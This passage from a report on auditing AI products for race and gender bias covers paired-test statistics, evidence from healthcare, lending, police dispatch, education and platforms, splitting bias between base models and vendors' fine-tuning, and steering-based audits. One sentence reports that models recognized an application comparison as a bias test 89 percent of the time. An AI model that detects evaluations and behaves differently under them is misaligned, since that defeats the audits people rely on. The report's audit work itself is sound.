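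gap = (b − c) / n = (42 − 18) / 1,000 = 0.024

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(60 − 0.576) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0077

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 0.9 to 3.9 points. If the inspector had treated the results as two separate groups of 1,000 instead of as pairs, the interval would have run from −1.5 to 6.3 points and the test would have been inconclusive. A smaller sample would also widen the interval. With 200 pairs, of which 8 favored one group and 4 the other, the gap would be 2 points and the interval would run from −1.4 to 5.4.

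McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the 42-to-18 split among the 60 differing pairs. If the name had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favor either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 1,000.

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. A thousand pairs made by combining 20 applications with 50 pairs of names contain less information than pairs made from 1,000 different applications. With the repeated applications, the inspector should average the results for each application and treat the 20 averages as the data. An inspector who makes many comparisons must also correct for the number of comparisons, as in a provenance test.

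### Separating bias from random variation

Many AI products choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers from an unchanged application. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this by running 16 invented medical cases repeatedly through six models, usually ten times each. Pairs of identical runs led to different decisions between 2.5 and 23.7 percent of the time, depending on the model. This rate, which they call the instability floor, also varied by type of decision. For one model, it was 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs.

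Many audits report a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes. Suppose the two versions of an application have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of getting a "high risk" label. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate is:

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = ½[2p₁(1 − p₁) + 2p₂(1 − p₂)] + (p₁ − p₂)²

The first term on the right is the rate at which two runs of the same version give different results, averaged over the two versions. Race adds only the square of the difference between the two probabilities. If the probabilities are 50 and 60 percent, the flip rate is 50 percent, while the average floor is already 49 percent. A ten-point difference in treatment raises the flip rate by only one point, so a flip rate close to the floor is not evidence of fairness.

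The direction of the changes is more informative than how often they occur. If identical rental applications got different labels 5 percent of the time, a flip rate of 6 percent would hardly stand out. But random changes should favor each group about equally often, so a split of 42 to 18 is hard to explain by chance.

An inspector who finds no gap should show that the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their triage data and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

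### Evidence from the five sectors

#### Healthcare

In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They presented each case with eight different patients, covering four races and two sexes, and either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name. All configurations received six cases the researchers had prepared, and most also received 50 written by a clinician. The models rated the patient's pain and decided whether to recommend an opioid.

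None of the 1,386 comparisons with White men was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, no difference in pain ratings exceeded 0.17 points. Six differences were significant under a narrower correction within one model's results, and all six meant higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. The opioid results are less precise, and in 9 of 238 comparisons Young and Matthews could not rule out a ten-percentage-point difference in how often a model offered an opioid.

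The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. Across models, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for White men ranged from 6 to 93 percent. Gemma 3 recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often on a commercial host than in a compressed local copy of the same weights, although the software and prompt format also differed. A hospital therefore needs to test the exact configuration it uses.

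In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested 20 teams of models, organizing each of five open-weight models, including Google's medical model MedGemma, into four kinds of team. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, which assessed an emergency patient separately, exchanged views over two rounds and then made a joint decision. The researchers ran each team three times on 120 real emergency cases, changing only the patient's stated race. In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams gave Black patients more urgent triage on average than White patients, and in the other three there was no gap.

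The gaps are very consistent but small. The largest average gap was 0.069 of a level on a five-level scale, equivalent to moving about 7 in 100 patients up one level. The 60 runs also share 120 cases and five models, so they are not independent confirmations.

More important for an inspector, neither discussion nor late corrections removed the bias. When Wang and colleagues deleted every mention of race before the final step, the gap changed by at most about 0.02, because the earlier assessments already reflected the patient's race. They call this laundering because each patient's record looks reasonable by itself and the disparity appears only when someone compares the two versions. Every model had at least one team structure with a gap at least as large as that of its separate assessments, but the structure varied by model. Testing a single model is therefore a poor substitute for running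 the whole system on both versions.

The two studies are compatible. Both found slight shifts toward more care for Black patients, the opposite of the undertreatment researchers have documented among human clinicians. Neither study tested a product in use at a hospital.

#### Housing

The largest gaps come from mortgage lending. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) started with 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Each was paired with a copy that placed the home in a mostly White area of the same metropolitan region with a similar average income. The prompt gave the area's minority share but not the applicant's race. Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7 percent of the applications from Hispanic areas in New York and 34.0 percent of their copies. Its average gap across five states was 12 percentage points,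 while a Mistral model's was 0.6.

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested lending and found no gap that remained after correction. They used names instead of neighborhoods, and their models were larger and newer, so the results do not contradict each other. Agarwal and colleagues may also have overstated the effect, because public mortgage data omit credit scores and savings, and a model without that information may rely more on the neighborhood.

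In an audit for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026, *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*) asked seven models, all since superseded, to recommend zip codes in four cities to home buyers of different races. In every city, at least one model steered Black and White buyers toward areas where more people of their own race lived. The pattern varied so much between cities that a result from Chicago is weak evidence about Houston. None of these studies covers tenant screening.

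#### Criminal justice

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave eleven models transcripts of emergency calls and compared how urgently they would send police. The caller described the suspect as a Black man in one version of each call and did not mention race in the other. Describing the suspect as Black raised the urgency score by 0.116 when he was drunk and aggressive outside a bar, but lowered it by 0.220 when he was following the caller home at night. An average over both scenarios would have hidden much of the effect.

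The versions differ in whether the caller mentions race at all, so the models may have responded to the extra detail rather than to the man's race. Adding a version with a White suspect would show which. The study also doesn't cover report-writing tools such as Axon's Draft One.

#### Education

Evidence on grading is limited. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports a single demonstration in which ChatGPT gave a third-grade essay a higher score when the prompt called the student White instead of Black. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) swapped gendered words in student essays and found small to medium changes in the models' feedback. Comments were often more directive on essays with female cues and more often suggested options on essays with male cues. This difference in tone may matter to students, but it doesn't show a difference in grades. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026)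 concludes that little is known about how such biases appear in automated writing feedback.

#### Online platforms

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, ran a far larger test, with 1.9 billion data points from 16 models. They inserted the names of different politicians, countries and companies into otherwise identical sentences and asked the models to classify each one, for example as positive or negative. The models favored left-wing politicians over right-wing ones and Western countries over poorer ones.

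A platform that used such a model to judge political posts could inherit this tendency. But the study is only indirect evidence about how platforms treat their users, because it concerns the subjects of a text rather than the users who write it, and it did not test a live feed or moderation system.

### What open weights add

Most of these researchers used at least some open-weight models. A downloaded model stays fixed during a test, and the tester can control its randomness, which some hosts do not allow. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always choose the most probable next word. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this with four models on their own computer, three gave identical decisions in all five runs. A hosted copy of gpt-oss-20b still gave inconsistent decisions in 22 of 960 comparisons, even though that model also has open weights, so the benefit comes from running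 the model oneself.

Testers can also repeat tests on a local model as many times as their computer can handle. Agarwal and colleagues ran 267,936 evaluations on one graphics processor. Cost is a weaker argument for local testing, since Young and Matthews spent only $14.68 on responses from commercial models.

Output probabilities can reveal effects that don't show up in the final answers. If one version of a rental application scores 74 and the other 71, neither gets a "high risk" label, so the pair counts as a match. The probabilities still differ by three points, and averaging over 1,000 pairs could reveal a much smaller shift. Elbouanani and colleagues calculated their bias scores from such probabilities.

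Private records can also stay on site. Wang and colleagues ran every model locally, so no text derived from patient records went to an outside service.

A vendor or deployer that runs the complete product on its own computers gets all of these benefits. An outsider with only the published base model can use it to rehearse, finding out which signals and applications produce gaps and estimating how many pairs the test needs before using a limited number of queries on the product.

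### What paired tests miss

Changing a name leaves other clues to race in place. If the applicant's address and school still suggest that the applicant is Black, a White-associated name only makes the clues conflict, and the measured gap may be too small. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, measured how much such clues reveal. They built a tool that California prosecutors used on at least 119,030 cases in 2025 to hide race in police reports before deciding on charges.

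Walia and colleagues had a language model rate the clues in 1,445 police reports, then used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was White. Given one report on a White person and one on a non-White person from the same county, the predictions ranked the two correctly 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without the details that California requires prosecutors to hide, including names and skin color, the ranking was still correct 70 percent of the time. Leaving out locations and other physical descriptions as well lowered accuracy to 63 percent.

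A paired test can also miss a rule that applies to everyone but hurts one group more. Suppose the screening product penalizes every dismissed eviction case, and Black applicants have more of them. Both copies of each application contain the same case and get the same label, so the test finds no gap. The inspector needs the results for real applicants to detect the disparity.

Unrealistic cases can hide an effect too. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated it in 61 to 100 percent of their answers, so those answers could not reveal bias. Models may also recognize a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a bias test 89 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for disguised comparisons.

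The people who use the product can change its effect. A landlord might reject everyone with a "high risk" label or make exceptions for applicants who seem likable, and those exceptions could widen or narrow the gap. Human reviewers in the Medicare pilot often approved requests that the AI had not. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* cites research finding that teachers tend to pass on AI feedback with few changes. To measure the effect on people, the inspector has to follow cases through to the final decision.

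### Differences, harms and legal violations

The 2.4-point gap in the invented example is a difference in answers, and it harms applicants only if landlords act on the labels. If landlords rejected everyone labeled "high risk", and the test applications resembled real ones, about 24 more of every 1,000 Black applicants would lose an apartment because of their names.

It can be hard to tell who is harmed. Wang and colleagues argue that triaging Black patients as more urgent is harmful, even though it might seem to benefit them, because it diverts limited emergency care from other patients and can lead to unnecessary tests. That is plausible, but they measured triage levels, not waiting times or patients' health.

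Whether a difference is illegal depends on the law that applies. Samad and colleagues distinguish disparate treatment, in which a decision depends on a protected trait or a close substitute for it, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice has unequal effects. A gap that appears when only the name changes is direct evidence of unequal treatment. A court would still have to decide whether the law covers the vendor and whether the product treated real applicants as it treated the test cases. Disparate impact claims in housing require evidence about actual outcomes, and their legal basis is less certain. In 2026 the US housing department proposed withdrawing its rule on such claims.

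A system can also create a legal problem without a gap in its decisions. The Mistral model denied mortgages at almost the same rate in White and minority areas, but it gave different reasons. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it cited "Other" for 51.3 percent of the originals and 7.7 percent of the copies. US lending rules require specific reasons for a denial, and Agarwal and colleagues consider an unexplained "Other" close to a violation.

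## Separating the base model's effect from the vendor's

A paired test can show that the finished product treats two groups differently, but not why. To find the cause, an inspector runs the same pairs through the base model alone, and then through versions that add the vendor's components one at a time. The inspector keeps the instructions and the scoring rule the same, so only the added component changes from one step to the next.

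### Adding one component at a time

Suppose a paired test finds that the invented tenant-screening product labels applications with Black-associated names "high risk" 11 percentage points more often than identical applications with White-associated names. The vendor lets the inspector run the product with either the original or the fine-tuned weights, and with the search tool on or off. The four versions have these gaps, in percentage points:

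| | Search tool off | Search tool on |
|---|---|---|
| **Original weights** | 2 | 3 |
| **Fine-tuned weights** | 6 | 11 |

If an inspector adds the fine-tuning first and then the search tool, the gap grows from 2 points to 6 and then to 11, so the inspector would attribute 4 points to fine-tuning and 5 to the search tool. If the inspector adds the search tool first, the gap grows from 2 points to 3 and then to 11, so the inspector would attribute 1 point to the search tool and 8 to fine-tuning.

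Neither inspector made a mistake, because each component increases the harm the other does. In this example, the search tool returns strangers' court records more often for the Black-associated names. The original model gives those records little weight, but training on past tenancies made it weigh them heavily, so a wrong record does more harm. Four of the 11 points appear only when both components are present.

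Averaging over the two orders gives 6 points to fine-tuning and 3 to the search tool. Together with the base model's 2 points, they add up to 11. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players:

share of component i = average over all orders of (gap once i joins − gap just before i joins)

The cost grows quickly. Three components require eight versions of the product, and ten require 1,024.

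The average is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it poorly predicts the effect of a repair. Removing the search tool from the finished product would shrink the gap by 5 points, compared with its average contribution of 3, and restoring the original weights would shrink it by 8, compared with an average of 6. An inspector should therefore publish all four gaps alongside any average. Each contribution is a difference between two measured gaps and carries the sampling error of both, so a test that easily confirms the 11-point gap may be too small to confirm the 1 point that the search tool adds to the original model's gap.

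The base model by itself produces a 2-point gap under the vendor's instructions. Switching to another base model could change the total gap by much more or less than 2 points, because a different model might learn something else from the same tenancy records. To measure the change, someone would have to fine-tune the second model on the vendor's data and rebuild the product around it.

### A comparison in hospital triage

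Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) made a one-step version of this comparison in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to assign children in an emergency department an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same cases, first unchanged and then with one added fact, such as the child's race, language or insurance. They instructed both models to ignore such facts.

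An added fact changed the original model's answer 16.0 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's 5.3 percent. But the fine-tuned model could still respond to an added fact. When the fact was that the child was having a seizure on arrival, it chose a more urgent level in every case, while the original model did so in 86 percent of cases.

Fine-tuning clearly made the model steadier, but the evidence that it reduced racial bias is weaker. The original model changed its answer in 15.9 percent of cases when told that a child was White and in 19.0 percent when told that the child was Black, so it was reacting mostly to any extra fact. After fine-tuning, the figures were 4.8 and 4.3 percent. The gap between the two rates shrank from about three points to half a point, a much smaller change than the fall in the overall rate.

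Fine-tuning also increased one effect that the overall rate did not show. When the added fact was that the child arrived during a busy night or weekend, the original model chose a less urgent level 7.1 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model did so 10.5 percent of the time. A hospital that looked only at the overall rate would conclude that fine-tuning had made the tool safer in every respect.

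Aljohani and colleagues also tested versions of Google's first MedGemma. One with 27 billion parameters changed its answer 41.2 percent of the time. They didn't test Gemma 3, the general model MedGemma was built on, so the results don't show whether Google's medical training caused the instability or Gemma 3 already had it.

### Three base models and their fine-tuned versions

*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, November 2026) reported a much larger audit of "decision models". These models assign a probability to each permitted answer instead of writing text, much as the screening product turns two logits into a score. Software usually acts on the answer without a person checking it. Companies already use one of these models, Jev, to score job candidates.

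The audit covered twelve models, one of them in two modes. Each of the 13 configurations made 126,000 decisions, for a total of 1,638,000. The questions came from three public tests:

- **BBQ** has 58,492 questions about people in short scenes. In half of its contexts, the text does not contain the answer, and a model that names someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype.
- **CrowS-Pairs** has 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other.
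- **SilverSpoon** has 3,000 moral dilemmas, many involving poverty. Richer and poorer annotators separately judged whether the person in each one did the right thing.

On BBQ's ambiguous questions, 97 of the 143 bias scores (one per category for each of 13 configurations, across 11 categories) differed significantly from zero, and 94 of those 97 followed the stereotype. Bias was therefore common, but these totals do not show where it came from. The audit's useful evidence on that comes from three fine-tuned models that Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested, each alongside its base model, all from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family.

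A model's SilverSpoon score is its rate of agreement with the richer annotators minus its rate with the poorer ones. In one dilemma, a farm worker who cannot afford water takes it illegally from a public well. The poorer annotators called this wrong, while the richer ones called it justified. If a model calls it wrong, its score moves slightly below zero.

| Base model | Base model's score | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model's score | Effect |
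|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | −0.087 | Nimble-9B | −0.090 | Inherited |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −0.016 | Tev1-4B | −0.079 | Induced |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −0.052 | Tev1-0.8B | +0.060 | Reversed |

The margin of error is about 0.02 on each score, so the 4B base model's score is indistinguishable from zero. Even within one model family and on one test, fine-tuning preserved the effect in one of the three pairs, created it in another and reversed it in the third.

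It is less clear what the effect is. The poorer annotators judged 64.1 percent of the acts wrong, and the richer ones 55.0 percent. A model that called every act wrong without reading it would score 0.550 − 0.641 = −0.091. A model that approved a random share q of the acts would, on average, score:

0.091 × (2q − 1)

With reasoning off, the 9B base model approved 1.6 percent of the acts. The formula gives a score of −0.088 for that rate, almost exactly the model's actual score. Tev1-0.8B approved 80.1 percent, and the formula gives +0.055, close to its actual score of +0.060. A model's overall approval rate can therefore produce these scores without any bias toward rich or poor.

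The comparison still correctly identifies the stage at which the behavior changed. Fine-tuning made the smallest model far more approving, while Nimble-9B kept its base model's tendency to condemn. But an inspector who described that tendency as an inherited bias toward poorer people's morals would be mislabeling it.

### Choosing the right baseline

Nimble-9B answers with a single letter and no reasoning. Its score is only 0.003 lower than that of its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, when the base model answers in the same mode. Qwen3.5-9B can also write out its reasoning before it answers, and in that mode it approved 93.3 percent of the acts and scored +0.092, which is 0.182 higher than Nimble-9B. An inspector who downloaded the base model and left reasoning on for the comparison would wrongly conclude that the vendor's fine-tuning had induced the effect.

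Turning reasoning off is also a vendor's choice, so the inspector can treat it as a component. Turning it off in the base model lowers the score by 0.179, and fine-tuning then lowers it by another 0.003. The vendor may still be responsible for nearly all of the change, but through a setting rather than its training data.

The baseline also has to be the model the vendor started from. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) tested four fine-tuned embedding models for gender bias. Embedding models turn a résumé or a job advertisement into a list of numbers so that software can match similar ones. Two of the four were made from the base size of Microsoft's E5 and two from its large size, but Yadav compared all four with the base-size original, so the results for the large models mix the effect of fine-tuning with that of size.

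The two smaller models are a fair comparison. Yadav measured how similarly a model represents men's and women's biographies within the same profession. The similarity was 0.776 in the original model. It barely changed, to 0.764, in a copy trained to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones, but fell to 0.599 in a copy trained to imitate a teacher model's output. That drop was unstable, and sometimes reversed, when Yadav corrected for the overall shape of the models' representations. The result is better evidence that the training method changes the representations than that it makes them more biased.

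For a hospital tool built on MedGemma 2, the right baseline depends on whose effect the inspector wants to measure. Comparing the tool with MedGemma 2 isolates the effect of the vendor's work, and comparing MedGemma 2 with Gemma 4 isolates the effect of Google's medical training. Comparing the tool with Gemma 4 measures both effects together.

### How answer order misleads

The order in which the test presents the options is a second source of false attribution. For each CrowS-Pairs pair, Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked models whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2, then swapped the sentences and asked again. The table gives the average probability that a model picked the stereotypical sentence, where 0.5 means no preference.

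| | Stereotypical sentence first | Stereotypical sentence second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (base) | 0.932 | 0.102 | 0.517 |
| Tev1-4B (fine-tuned) | 0.297 | 0.752 | 0.525 |

Fine-tuning cut the figure from 0.932 to 0.297 in the first order and raised it from 0.102 to 0.752 in the second, but the averages across both orders are nearly the same. The base model tends to answer "yes" whatever the sentences are, and the fine-tuned model leans toward "no", so an inspector who tested only one order would mistake these tendencies for responses to the stereotypes.

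Answer order also affected choices on BBQ. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues swapped the first two of the three answers, Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice in 40 to 67 percent of cases with reasoning on, depending on the category, and in 18 to 27 percent with reasoning off. Nimble-9B did so in 13 to 25 percent, so comparing it only with the reasoning-on base model would overstate the effect of fine-tuning. In the 4B pair, fine-tuning made the answers less stable, significantly so in ten of the 11 categories. Random variation cannot explain these results, since repeating the test with the questions shuffled changed only about 0.5 percent of decisions.

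The remedy is to put every question to both versions with the answers in both orders, then compare the versions' averages. The screening product has no list of answers to reorder, but the inspector can reverse its question by asking whether the applicant is likely to miss rent payments. If a model outputs "no" to both questions about the same applicant, it is biased toward "no".

The base model and the product also need to be tested with the same form of question. Vohra and Ravikiran describe an earlier benchmark on charitable aid in which the same models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. They found no such reversal in hiring, lending or triage. Still, an inspector who has the base model rate applicants individually and the product rank them could blame the vendor for a difference caused by the test.

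### Can one audit cover many products?

Comparing versions of every product is expensive. Published weights would be far more useful if the findings from an audit of one base model also held for the hundreds of products built on it. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether they would.

#### The dispute up to 2024

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that a bias correction can last through later fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa, a small language model that developers fine-tune to classify text. Hate-speech filters built on such models often flagged harmless sentences like "I am a Muslim". Jin and colleagues trained a filter to rely less on the names of groups, then fine-tuned it on new posts without further correction. On a measure of how unevenly false alarms fell across groups, it scored 10.0,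 compared with 17.7 for a filter that had two rounds of ordinary training. Making the correction during the final training reduced the score further, to 4.8.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They tested the idea that a base model's biases carry over into its products, which they named the bias transfer hypothesis. They altered the biases in RoBERTa's weights in several ways, then fine-tuned each version to guess people's occupations from their biographies. However strongly they corrected the base model, the final classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

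The fine-tuning data explained most of the remaining bias. In occupations where 10 percent more of the biographies were by or about women, the classifier's success rate for women relative to men was about 6.5 percent higher. But the base model still mattered, because balancing the numbers of men and women in the data did not remove the bias. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated the experiments with a similar model, BERT, and reached mostly the same conclusions. However, they reduced the bias by deleting 75 gender-related words from the biographies, which suggests that balancing had failed because the biographies still contained clues to gender.

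Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found that bias from the original training clearly carried over into fine-tuned image models. They added a yellow square to some pictures of dogs in the original training data, then fine-tuned the model on other pictures without squares. The finished model still made more mistakes when a square appeared. Fine-tuning on data in which the squares appeared at random removed the problem if every layer could change, but not if only the last layer could.

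Salman and colleagues explain why this happens with a simple model that multiplies each input x by weights w. For a training example with correct answer y, the gradient is:

(σ(w·x) − y) x

Here σ converts the score w·x to a probability. Each training step therefore moves the weights along one of the training inputs. If a feature v is absent from every training input, meaning v·x = 0 for each one, then w·v never changes and the model treats the feature as it did before.

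Language models are far more complicated, so for them this is only a tendency. If none of the screening vendor's 50,000 tenancy records mentions a dismissed eviction case, fine-tuning may leave the way the base model treats such cases largely intact. If thousands of records do, the vendor's data will probably shape how the model treats them. This helps reconcile the 2022 results, because every biography Steed and colleagues used for fine-tuning carried information about gender and occupation, while Salman and colleagues' pictures contained nothing to correct the response to the squares.

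#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many vendors now adapt a model by writing instructions instead of changing its weights. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias survives this kind of adaptation. They suspected that earlier studies had conflicted partly because researchers measured bias differently in the base model and the product, so their own study used the same measure for both. They gave four open-weight models sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to.

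The models leaned toward men for some occupations and women for others, and this pattern barely changed when Sivakumar and colleagues added instructions and worked examples. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the leanings before and after was at least 0.94 for every model. On a separate test, it was at least 0.98 for age but was as low as 0.42 for nationality. A high correlation means the pattern survived, but the bias can still shrink. In Llama 3 70B, instructions alone reduced the average leaning from 22.0 to 9.9 percent.

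General instruction training also seems to leave much of the pattern in place. For two models, Sivakumar and colleagues found a correlation above 0.98 between leanings before and after such training. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that instruction training mostly preserved the ranking of demographic groups on a measure of expertise, but widened the differences in reading level between answers for people of different ages and education levels.

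Fine-tuning for a specific product has less predictable effects. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also tested Clef-flash, a second model made from Qwen3.5-9B. On BBQ's ambiguous questions about rich and poor people, where a score of zero means no bias, the base model scored 1.1 with reasoning off, Nimble-9B scored 1.5, and Clef-flash scored 42.0. An audit of the base model would have closely predicted Nimble-9B's score but missed the severe bias in Clef-flash.

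Part of the difference comes from how often the models decline to answer. Across all of BBQ's ambiguous questions, Nimble-9B chose an option such as "can't be determined" 92 percent of the time, and Clef-flash did so only 40 percent of the time. That option is the correct answer to these questions, so Clef-flash's lower rate is itself a fault, and testing its base model did not reveal it.

An audit of a base model is a fairly good guide to the direction of bias in products that add only instructions, though not to its size. For a fine-tuned product, the audit is mainly useful for deciding what to test. The base model is also useful as a reference point, including for comparing internal states, as in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026).

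### Do products with the same base model fail the same people?

If two screening products wrongly reject different applicants, a person turned away by one landlord can try another. If both products reject the same people, those people may find nowhere to live. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this:

H = share of people whom every product fails / product of the individual failure rates

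Suppose two products each wrongly reject 20 percent of reliable tenants. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would reject the same 4 percent. If both actually reject the same 12 percent, H is 3, so shared failures are three times as common as they would be by chance.

Bommasani and colleagues expected systems that share components to have higher H. This held reliably for systems that shared training data, but results were mixed for those that shared a foundation model. The adaptation method made a large difference. Systems that kept the foundation model fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top failed the same people more consistently than systems that fine-tuned the model. The experiments used RoBERTa and the image model CLIP, so the result may not hold for today's larger models.

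*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 open models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. Sharing an architecture was associated with about 8 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a developer with about 7. These are indirect measures of a common base model, since two models can have the same architecture without sharing any weights. More accurate models also chose the same wrong answers more often, even when they had different architectures and developers.

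Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If every firm used the same model with the same settings, they would all interview the same quarter, and 75 percent would get none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so not every exclusion is necessarily a mistake.

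Models from different companies can make similar errors without sharing a base model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Overlapping training data is one possible reason. If two products reject the same applicants, that therefore doesn't show that they share a base model or, if they do, that the base model is the cause. A more informative test would compare pairs of products that share a base model with pairs that don't, using the same applicants and accounting for each product's overall accuracy.

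Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm for all decisions of the same kind makes it more likely that some people will be shut out everywhere. They also note that a single system can combine many algorithms and perform at least as well as those algorithms did separately. An applicant whom the combined system wrongly rejects would still need a way to appeal.

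### When the vendor withholds the fine-tuned model

The comparisons above require only outputs, so an inspector may still be able to make them if the vendor keeps the fine-tuned weights private. For the screening product, an inspector can run the open base model with and without court records in its input to obtain the gaps of 2 and 3 points. If a test account also lets the inspector include or omit court records, running the product gives the other two gaps, 6 and 11. The inspector also needs the vendor's instructions and scoring rule to run the base model in the same way. Otherwise, the share attributed to fine-tuning includes the effects of both.

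With less access, the inspector can divide the gap less finely:

| What the inspector has | What the inspector can infer |
|---|---|
| Base model, and a product whose search tool stays on | How much all the vendor's additions changed the gap, but not the share of each |
| Base model and product, but not the instructions | Whether the product's gap lies outside the range the base model produces under many plausible instructions |
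| Base model only | Which effects to look for in the product, but not whether it has them |
| Product only | Whether the product treats groups differently, but not why |

When the instructions are secret, the inspector can write 20 plausible versions and try each one on the base model. If the base model's gap stays between 1 and 4 points while the product's is 11, something the vendor added very probably caused most of the difference. If the base model's gap is also about 11 points, the product may have inherited it, or the vendor may have removed the original fault and introduced another of similar size. Comparing individual applications helps distinguish these two cases, because an inherited gap should mostly affect the same pairs in both models, while a new fault would probably affect different ones.

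Jev illustrates the last row of the table. Its vendor, TypeSafe AI, has not disclosed what model Jev uses and offers it only through its own servers and those of resellers. Mozo Quesada and colleagues could still measure Jev's behavior, and found that it declined to answer 99.5 percent of BBQ's ambiguous questions. Its decisions therefore looked almost unbiased, but the probabilities behind them leaned toward the stereotype in all 11 categories. When asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, Jev gave the judge a probability of 0.36, the cook 0.00 and "can't be determined" the rest. Without a base model to run for comparison, the researchers could not tell whether the lean came from an underlying model or from TypeSafe's own training.

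A closed base model is less of an obstacle if the vendor names it and its developer still sells access to the exact version. The inspector can then give the base model and the vendor's system the same cases and compare their answers. If the developer has withdrawn that version, only someone who kept a copy of the model or a record of its answers can supply the baseline.

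## Looking inside for reliance on race or gender

The decision model Jev left almost every ambiguous question unanswered, but the probabilities behind its answers leaned toward stereotypes. An inspector who has a model's weights can also examine the activations that the model computes before it produces an answer. Several research groups have used these activations to test whether a decision depends on race or gender, even in models whose answers look fair. These tests can find a dependence that a paired test misses, but it is harder to tell whether the dependence affects real applicants.

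### Concepts as directions

A token's activations at one layer, often several thousand numbers, mark a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space. For example, activations from texts about women tend to lie further along one direction than activations from similar texts about men.

Researchers usually find the direction by running two contrasting sets of texts through the model, averaging the activations for each set and subtracting one average from the other. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* describes finding a direction for expertise this way, with sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" in one set and sentences from beginners in the other. A new text's distance along the direction, called its projection, then measures how strongly the concept is present.

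A concept's presence in the activations is weak evidence of bias, because a model must represent gender just to choose the right pronoun. To test whether a decision depends on the concept, researchers use activation steering, which pushes the activations along the direction that represents the concept, and see whether the answer changes. In the expertise study, steering Gemma 2 2B toward expertise raised the share of job candidates it accepted from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and steering it away from expertise lowered the share to 24.8 percent.

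### The six steps of a steering audit

Casper and colleagues made the case for white-box audits without setting out a procedure for one. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, propose a procedure with six steps, which they illustrate with a bank that uses a language model to rate loan applicants:

1. The auditor describes the context, including who uses the model, what goes in and what comes out. Here, financial profiles go in and a rating of "Good" or "Bad" comes out.
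2. The auditor states a requirement. The output should either stay the same when a concept changes (invariance) or respond to it (dependence). The rating should not vary with gender, but it should vary with credit history.
3. The auditor writes test inputs that suit the context, with any explicit mention of gender removed or set to "unknown".
4. The auditor finds the gender direction, using a separate set of texts that need not concern loans.
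5. The auditor steers the model along the direction by different amounts while it processes each test input, and records the outputs.
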